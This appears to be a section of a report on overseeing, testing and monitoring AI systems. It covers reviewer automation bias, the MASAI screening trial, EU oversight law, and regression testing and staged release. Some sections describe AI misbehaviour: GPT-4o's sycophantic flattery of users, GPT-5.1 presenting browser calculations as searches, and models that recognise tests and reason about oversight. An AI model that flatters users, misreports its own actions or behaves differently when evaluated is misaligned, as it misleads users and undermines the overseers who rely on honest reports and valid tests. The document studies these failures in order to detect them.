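Feedback appears to matter as much as how often targets appear. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) tested several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most of them failed. A short practice session with frequent targets and immediate feedback did help, and the benefit carried over to later periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

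Another remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested this and two similar methods, such as making people wait for the advice, on 199 participants. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but did not eliminate it. Participants also liked these methods less. Judging a case independently takes longer than glancing at a recommendation, so the retailer might reserve this method for expensive decisions and appeals.

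Reviewers need enough time to disagree with the AI. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that giving people more time helped them move away from the AI's advice when its confidence was low and the advice was wrong. This suggests giving reviewers more time for uncertain cases instead of setting the same time target for every case. Very short review times are a warning sign of reflexive acceptance. Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank should not be able to claim that people supervise an agent if the approval logs show such acceptance.

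A low rate of disagreement is harder to interpret. If reviewers overrule 1% of decisions, the system may be nearly always right, or the reviewers may be approving decisions without checking them properly. The retailer can tell which only by planting errors or having experts regrade a sample.

Reviewers also need the power to overrule the system without being penalised, although there is less experimental evidence for this. If employees must justify in writing every refund they block but not those they approve, or must meet a target of 60 reviews an hour, approving is the safer choice for them. Requiring a brief reason for both choices would remove part of that imbalance.

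Finally, reviewers may lose the skill that makes them useful. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed some colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. They found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these unassisted examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall. Deciding some requests without AI would help employees maintain their skills and would show whether those skills are declining.

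### Allocating radiologists' time in breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is the largest completed test of using risk scores to decide how much human review each case gets. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

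The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the final group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
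| Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. Reading every examination once instead of twice would have cut the work by 50%, so only about one examination in nine can have had a second reading.

Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The final results therefore focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026). If single reading had caused radiologists to miss dangerous cancers, more interval cancers should have appeared.

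The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result narrowly met their standard. It shows that the AI group was not much worse off, but not that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48), though the researchers presented these counts as descriptive only. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

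MASAI supports using scores to decide how many people look at a case, but not letting the software clear women by itself, because at least one radiologist read every examination. It tested the scores and the marks on the images together, so its results can't separate their effects. The results come from one country's screening programme and one company's software.

In the Norwegian study, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%. More than half of the interval cancers, which the Norwegian radiologists had not found, would therefore have received a single reading under MASAI's rule. A second reading would not have caught all of them, since some interval cancers are invisible at screening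 or develop later.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Any examination with a high AI score went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design guards against automation bias and performed better than conventional reading, but it adds to the radiologists' work, whereas MASAI's design reduces it.

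Risk scores can also be used to decide who gets a more sensitive test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI risk score was high, those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. For such women, a more sensitive scan may be more useful than having another radiologist look at the same image. More evidence on AI in screening should come from England, where a new trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

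### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the provider, which develops the system, must enable the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

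For systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, *Article 14* also forbids the deployer to act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing the text of Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for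 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate for reviewers. A company could train its staff about automation bias, give them a button to overrule the system and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The physicians in the AI-literacy trial were misled even after 20 hours of training, so awareness alone is weak evidence that oversight works. A measured catch rate would be much stronger evidence.

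Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has restricted automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision without meaningful human involvement only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Refusing a loan would have a significant enough effect to fall under Article 22, but refusing a $40 refund probably would not.

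An employee who approves every output without considering it is not meaningfully involved in the decision. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A company that adds a person at the last step may therefore still be subject to Article 22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

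The GDPR may soon change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, and the current Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

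## Releasing new versions and measuring failures in use

Failure rates, thresholds and reviewers' catch rates describe one version of a system, and systems change often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch in ChatGPT. Any new model, instruction or tool can fix some failures and cause others, so a team has to test each new version before release and keep measuring failures afterwards.

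The invented retailer could follow this procedure:

1. Freeze the new version, including its model, instructions, tools and settings. If anyone changes one of these later, the tests start again.
2. Write down the limits that the version must meet.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same test cases, with the same grader.
4. Read every case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.
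5. Run the new version in shadow, which means that it receives live requests but the team only records its decisions and does not use them.
6. Let the new version decide a small share of requests, then a larger one.
7. Keep the old version ready to take over again.

The retailer might allow no critical failures, no new kind of serious failure, and a failure rate at most one percentage point above the old version's.

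### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the retailer runs both versions of its invented assistant on 500 random requests.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 458 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 20 | 10 |

The new version fixes 20 requests and breaks 12, so the failure rate falls from 6.0% to 4.4%, a net gain of 1.6 percentage points. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether luck could explain the gain. It ignores the 468 requests on which the versions agree. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 32 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The exact form of the test computes the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12:

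p = 2 × [C(32, 0) + C(32, 1) + … + C(32, 12)] / 2^32 ≈ 0.22

Luck alone would produce such a split about one time in five, so the split is weak evidence that the new version is better. A smaller test can provide stronger evidence if the split is more uneven. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has an example with only 20 cases, of which eight were fixed and one broke, and p is about 0.04.

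A high p-value doesn't show that the versions are equally good either. The 95% interval for the gain is approximately

(20 − 12)/500 ± 1.96 × √(20 + 12 − (20 − 12)²/500) / 500

which runs from 0.6 points worse to 3.8 points better. The new version therefore meets the limit of at most one point worse, although the retailer can't yet claim an improvement. If fixes and breaks continued in the same proportions, it would take about 1,100 requests to bring p below 0.05.

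Evaluators often run both versions on the same cases but compare only the overall scores, as if the cases had been different. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that this overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 when both versions score around 50% and disagree on 10% of cases. Evaluators can then mistake a real decline for noise. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided McNemar test, which tests only whether the new version is worse. This suits a change meant to save money, where nobody expects an improvement.

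The change may not have caused all 12 broken cases. If every request had a 5% chance of failing at random, two runs of the same version would disagree on about 48 of 500 requests. To find out which failures the change caused, the team can run each broken case another ten times on both versions. Suppose 11 of them fail about equally often with both, but in the other, the new version pays $90 to another customer with the same name every time, and the old version never fails. This is a new kind of serious failure, so the retailer should not release the new version, whatever the net gain.

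Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping cases on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, and they could cut one benchmark almost in half this way. Comparing versions then takes less testing, but the team can no longer estimate the failure rate from the remaining cases. It could also miss a new failure on a dropped case that it had assumed was safe.

### Repeated looks and perfect scores

A 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the team looks at the result once. If two versions are equally good and the team computes p after every 100 cases, up to 500, the chance of getting p below 0.05 at least once is about 14%. With 20 evenly spaced looks, it is about 25%. To avoid this, the team can fix the number of cases in advance and compute p only at the end, or use a stricter limit, such as 1.6% at each of five looks. Weaker evidence can be enough to stop a release early for suspected harm,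 because a false alarm then only delays the release.

Testing many versions produces false alarms, just as testing many groups of customers does. If engineers choose the best of 20 sets of instructions, they should test it again on cases they didn't use to choose it.

A perfect score on the regression collection shows that past fixes still work, but it is weak evidence about new failures. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of an insurer where somebody shortens a coding agent's instructions by deleting a line that forbids it to log customers' data. The insurer's privacy script still passes because it checks only fields marked as personal, and the customer's name and phone number are in a free-text field. A separate check catches the problem, but only because somebody had thought to write it.

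*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) advises teams to track pass rates over batches of runs rather than block a change because of one noisy run. This is sensible for ordinary failures, but a single confirmed payment to a stranger during testing should still block the release.

### Shadow running and staged release

Shadow running shows how the new version handles current requests before it can affect anyone. The invented retailer would have to connect the new version to a copy of the payment software, or customers would get two refunds. The method works best for single decisions. In a conversation, the customer replies to the old version's messages, so once the two versions' replies diverge, the rest of the exchange no longer tests the new one.

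OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations gives similar information without live traffic. Williams and colleagues found that it would have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release. The model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. For coding agents, the researchers kept the unreleased model off live systems, where it might have done the damage they wanted to predict. Another model imitated the tools' responses instead. A third model was given a real record and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% when the imitator could consult the original code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour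 rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

The next step is to let the new version make real decisions for a few customers. The table shows how long the invented retailer would wait, on average, to see a failure that happens once in 5,000 requests.

| Share of requests | Requests a day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5 days |
| 100% | 10,000 | Half a day |

Releasing the new version to a small share of customers limits the damage but delays the discovery of rare failures, so a week without observed failures at 1% is weak evidence that there are none. The retailer should assign customers to versions at random and compare both versions over the same days. Otherwise a busy holiday weekend could make the new version look worse than it is.

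Going back to the old version also takes preparation. That version must be able to read any records the new one has written, and the model's supplier must still offer the old model. Going back does not reverse refunds already paid.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results are a poor guide to real use if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed-source model families, the newest model did best. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

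Williams and colleagues also found that, without being prompted, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples from tests for scheming and cheating, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

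Tests built from real traffic lack the obvious clues that they are tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Developers can also compare their other tests with live traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how often, in safety tests and in deployment, the model mentioned being tested. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, where recognising an attack may be useful.

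Neither approach solves the whole problem. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues found that replacing up to the last nine messages of a conversation still left traces of the model family that had written the rest. Replayed traffic contains only what users have already asked, so developers still need artificial tests for rare and dangerous situations, and these tests are often the easiest for a model to recognise.

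### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had tested the update offline on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and had run safety tests that focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Experts also tried the model by hand. In an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update.

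None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user data from the A/B test and launched it. That data was a poor check for sycophancy because people sometimes rate agreeable answers highly. The update had also added users' ratings as a training signal, so the test partly favored the same tendency that training had strengthened. OpenAI also believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem.

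The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. OpenAI's account does not include how often the model gave sycophantic answers before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was or how large a test would have been needed to detect it.

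### Anthropic's quality problems with Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a 2026 decline in quality that had three separate causes and took much longer to diagnose.

| Change | Dates | What internal checks showed | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
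| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour; a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | No problem | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | No regressions in the tests Anthropic ran | Lower coding quality |

More testing would have helped with only some of these problems. Anthropic's tests had detected that lower reasoning effort reduced quality, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use because it appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

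The short-message instruction passed because the tests were too narrow. When Anthropic later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Drops this small are easy to miss even with the right test. If two versions disagree on 10% of 500 cases, McNemar's test will detect a decline of three percentage points only about half the time.

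Users reported the problems. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms it describes are similar to those she found.

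Anthropic promised to have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to its instructions. Changes that might reduce quality will also go through a waiting period and a gradual rollout. The gradual rollout may help most with diagnosis, because some users stay on the old version for comparison.

### What to monitor after release

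*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, sorts monitoring into six kinds. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. The examples come from the invented refund assistant.

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of refund decisions that are wrong |
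| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Delays in the order database |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Customers who give up before a decision |
| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Fraudsters who split one claim into five |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Refusals that break consumer law |
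| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Worse service for one group across many shops |

Participants in the NIST AI 800-4 report described a lack of trusted standards for nearly all of this. They wanted help choosing baselines, deciding how large a deviation should trigger action, and detecting gradual decline. They also reported logs scattered across systems, high costs and rapid changes by suppliers. The report documents these gaps but does not test solutions. Its participants were not a random sample, so it can't show how common each problem is.

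### Random audits and delayed answers

Practitioners also reported that they lacked ground truth. Often nobody knows at the time whether a decision was right, and finding out may be slow, expensive or impossible.

Suppose the invented assistant makes 100 wrong payments every week, and customers report 40 of them within a week and the rest within 60 days. A chart of known errors by date of decision would always seem to show a recent improvement, because customers have not yet reported most of the latest errors. The retailer should treat each week's figures as provisional until 60 days have passed.

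A random audit can estimate how often the system fails sooner than waiting for outcomes. Employees could grade 100 decisions a day from a random sample drawn before the outcomes are known, then compare their grades with the evidence that emerges over the next 60 days. If that evidence often contradicts the grades, the audit needs correcting.

### Who complains

Most failures draw no complaint from the user. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found a failure in 63% of them, and 79% of those failures were invisible, meaning that the user gave no sign of a problem. Part of this is unavoidable, since most of the conversations had only one user message and so no later turn in which to object. But even in longer conversations, 50% were invisible. When the researchers had newer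 models answer 2,000 of the questions, failures were much less common, but most were still invisible.

The people who complain are also not typical. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) sorts users by how skilfully they work with AI. The least skilled had failures in 24% of conversations, and 85.6% of these failures were invisible. The most skilled attempted harder tasks and had failures in 64% of conversations, but only 22.1% of these were invisible. Failures with some visible sign therefore occurred in about 3% of the least skilled users' conversations and 50% of the most skilled users'. A team that set its priorities by complaints would mostly fix experts' problems. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that many people said they restarted the conversation or switched to another tool after a bad answer, and that inexperienced users often didn't know they could give feedback.

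Complaints are still the best way to discover unexpected failures, as the Claude Code case shows, but receiving few complaints is not evidence of a low failure rate.

### Drift and changes by suppliers

Drift in the inputs can raise a system's failure rate even when the system has not changed. Suppose the invented assistant fails on 30% of gift-card requests and 2% of others. If gift cards go from 2% of requests in November to 6% in January, the overall failure rate rises from about 2.6% to 3.7%. The retailer can recognise this drift by tracking the share and failure rate of each kind of request. If the shares change but the failure rates within each kind stay the same, the overall rate has changed because the mix of requests has changed. If the rates within each kind rise, the cause may be the system, its supplier or harder requests of the same kind.

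The retailer can check for changes by the supplier by running the same set of cases every day. If the results worsen when the retailer's own engineers have changed nothing, the supplier may have altered the model or the way it runs. The grader must also stay the same, or the retailer may mistake a change in the grader for a change in the assistant. Kübler and colleagues cite research in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9% under changes that should in theory have made no difference. The retailer should therefore record several weeks of normal variation before it treats one day's poor results as a warning.

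### Setting an alert

A lower alert threshold shortens the delay in detecting a problem but causes more false alarms. In an invented example, employees audit 100 random decisions a day, and the normal failure rate is 3%.

| Alert when the day's audit finds at least | False alarms if the rate stays at 3% | Average time to notice a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 failures | 30 a year | 2 days |
| 8 failures | 4 a year | 4 days |
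| 10 failures | 1 every three years | 13 days |

Each day at 6% means about 300 extra wrong decisions, so the harm to customers from waiting for 10 failures would far outweigh the work of investigating a false alarm every few months. If 30 alarms a year were too many to investigate properly, employees might begin to ignore them, so eight failures is a reasonable threshold here. Combining several days' audits would also detect smaller rises. A single critical failure, from any source, should trigger an alarm.

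An alert also needs someone responsible for it and a planned response. The retailer could decide in advance to stop automatic payments immediately after a critical failure, and to run a larger audit before switching versions if the daily count is high.

### Turning incidents into test cases

After an incident, the team should first stop further harm and save the full record, including the version of every component. It can then reproduce the failure in a copy of the system and write a test case for it. The test should fail on the faulty version, to show that it detects the fault, and pass on the repaired one.

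One test case is rarely enough to check a repair. If the invented assistant paid the wrong Maria Garcia, a repair might work for that name but fail for other customers who share a name. The team should write variations of the case and search past decisions for the same mistake, since other victims may not have noticed it. The original case, the variations and any past mistakes the team finds all belong in the regression collection, not in the random sample.

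Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for an incident write the test for it, and that organisations track how long this takes. Organisations can also compare how many regressions their tests catch before release with how many are found only in use. If the number found in use grows, the tests are missing more regressions.

Other organisations could learn from the same incidents, but the ways of sharing them are poor. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and that public incident databases each use their own criteria. Companies also have little incentive to publish their failures. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic are useful partly because such detailed accounts are uncommon, but each company chose what to include.
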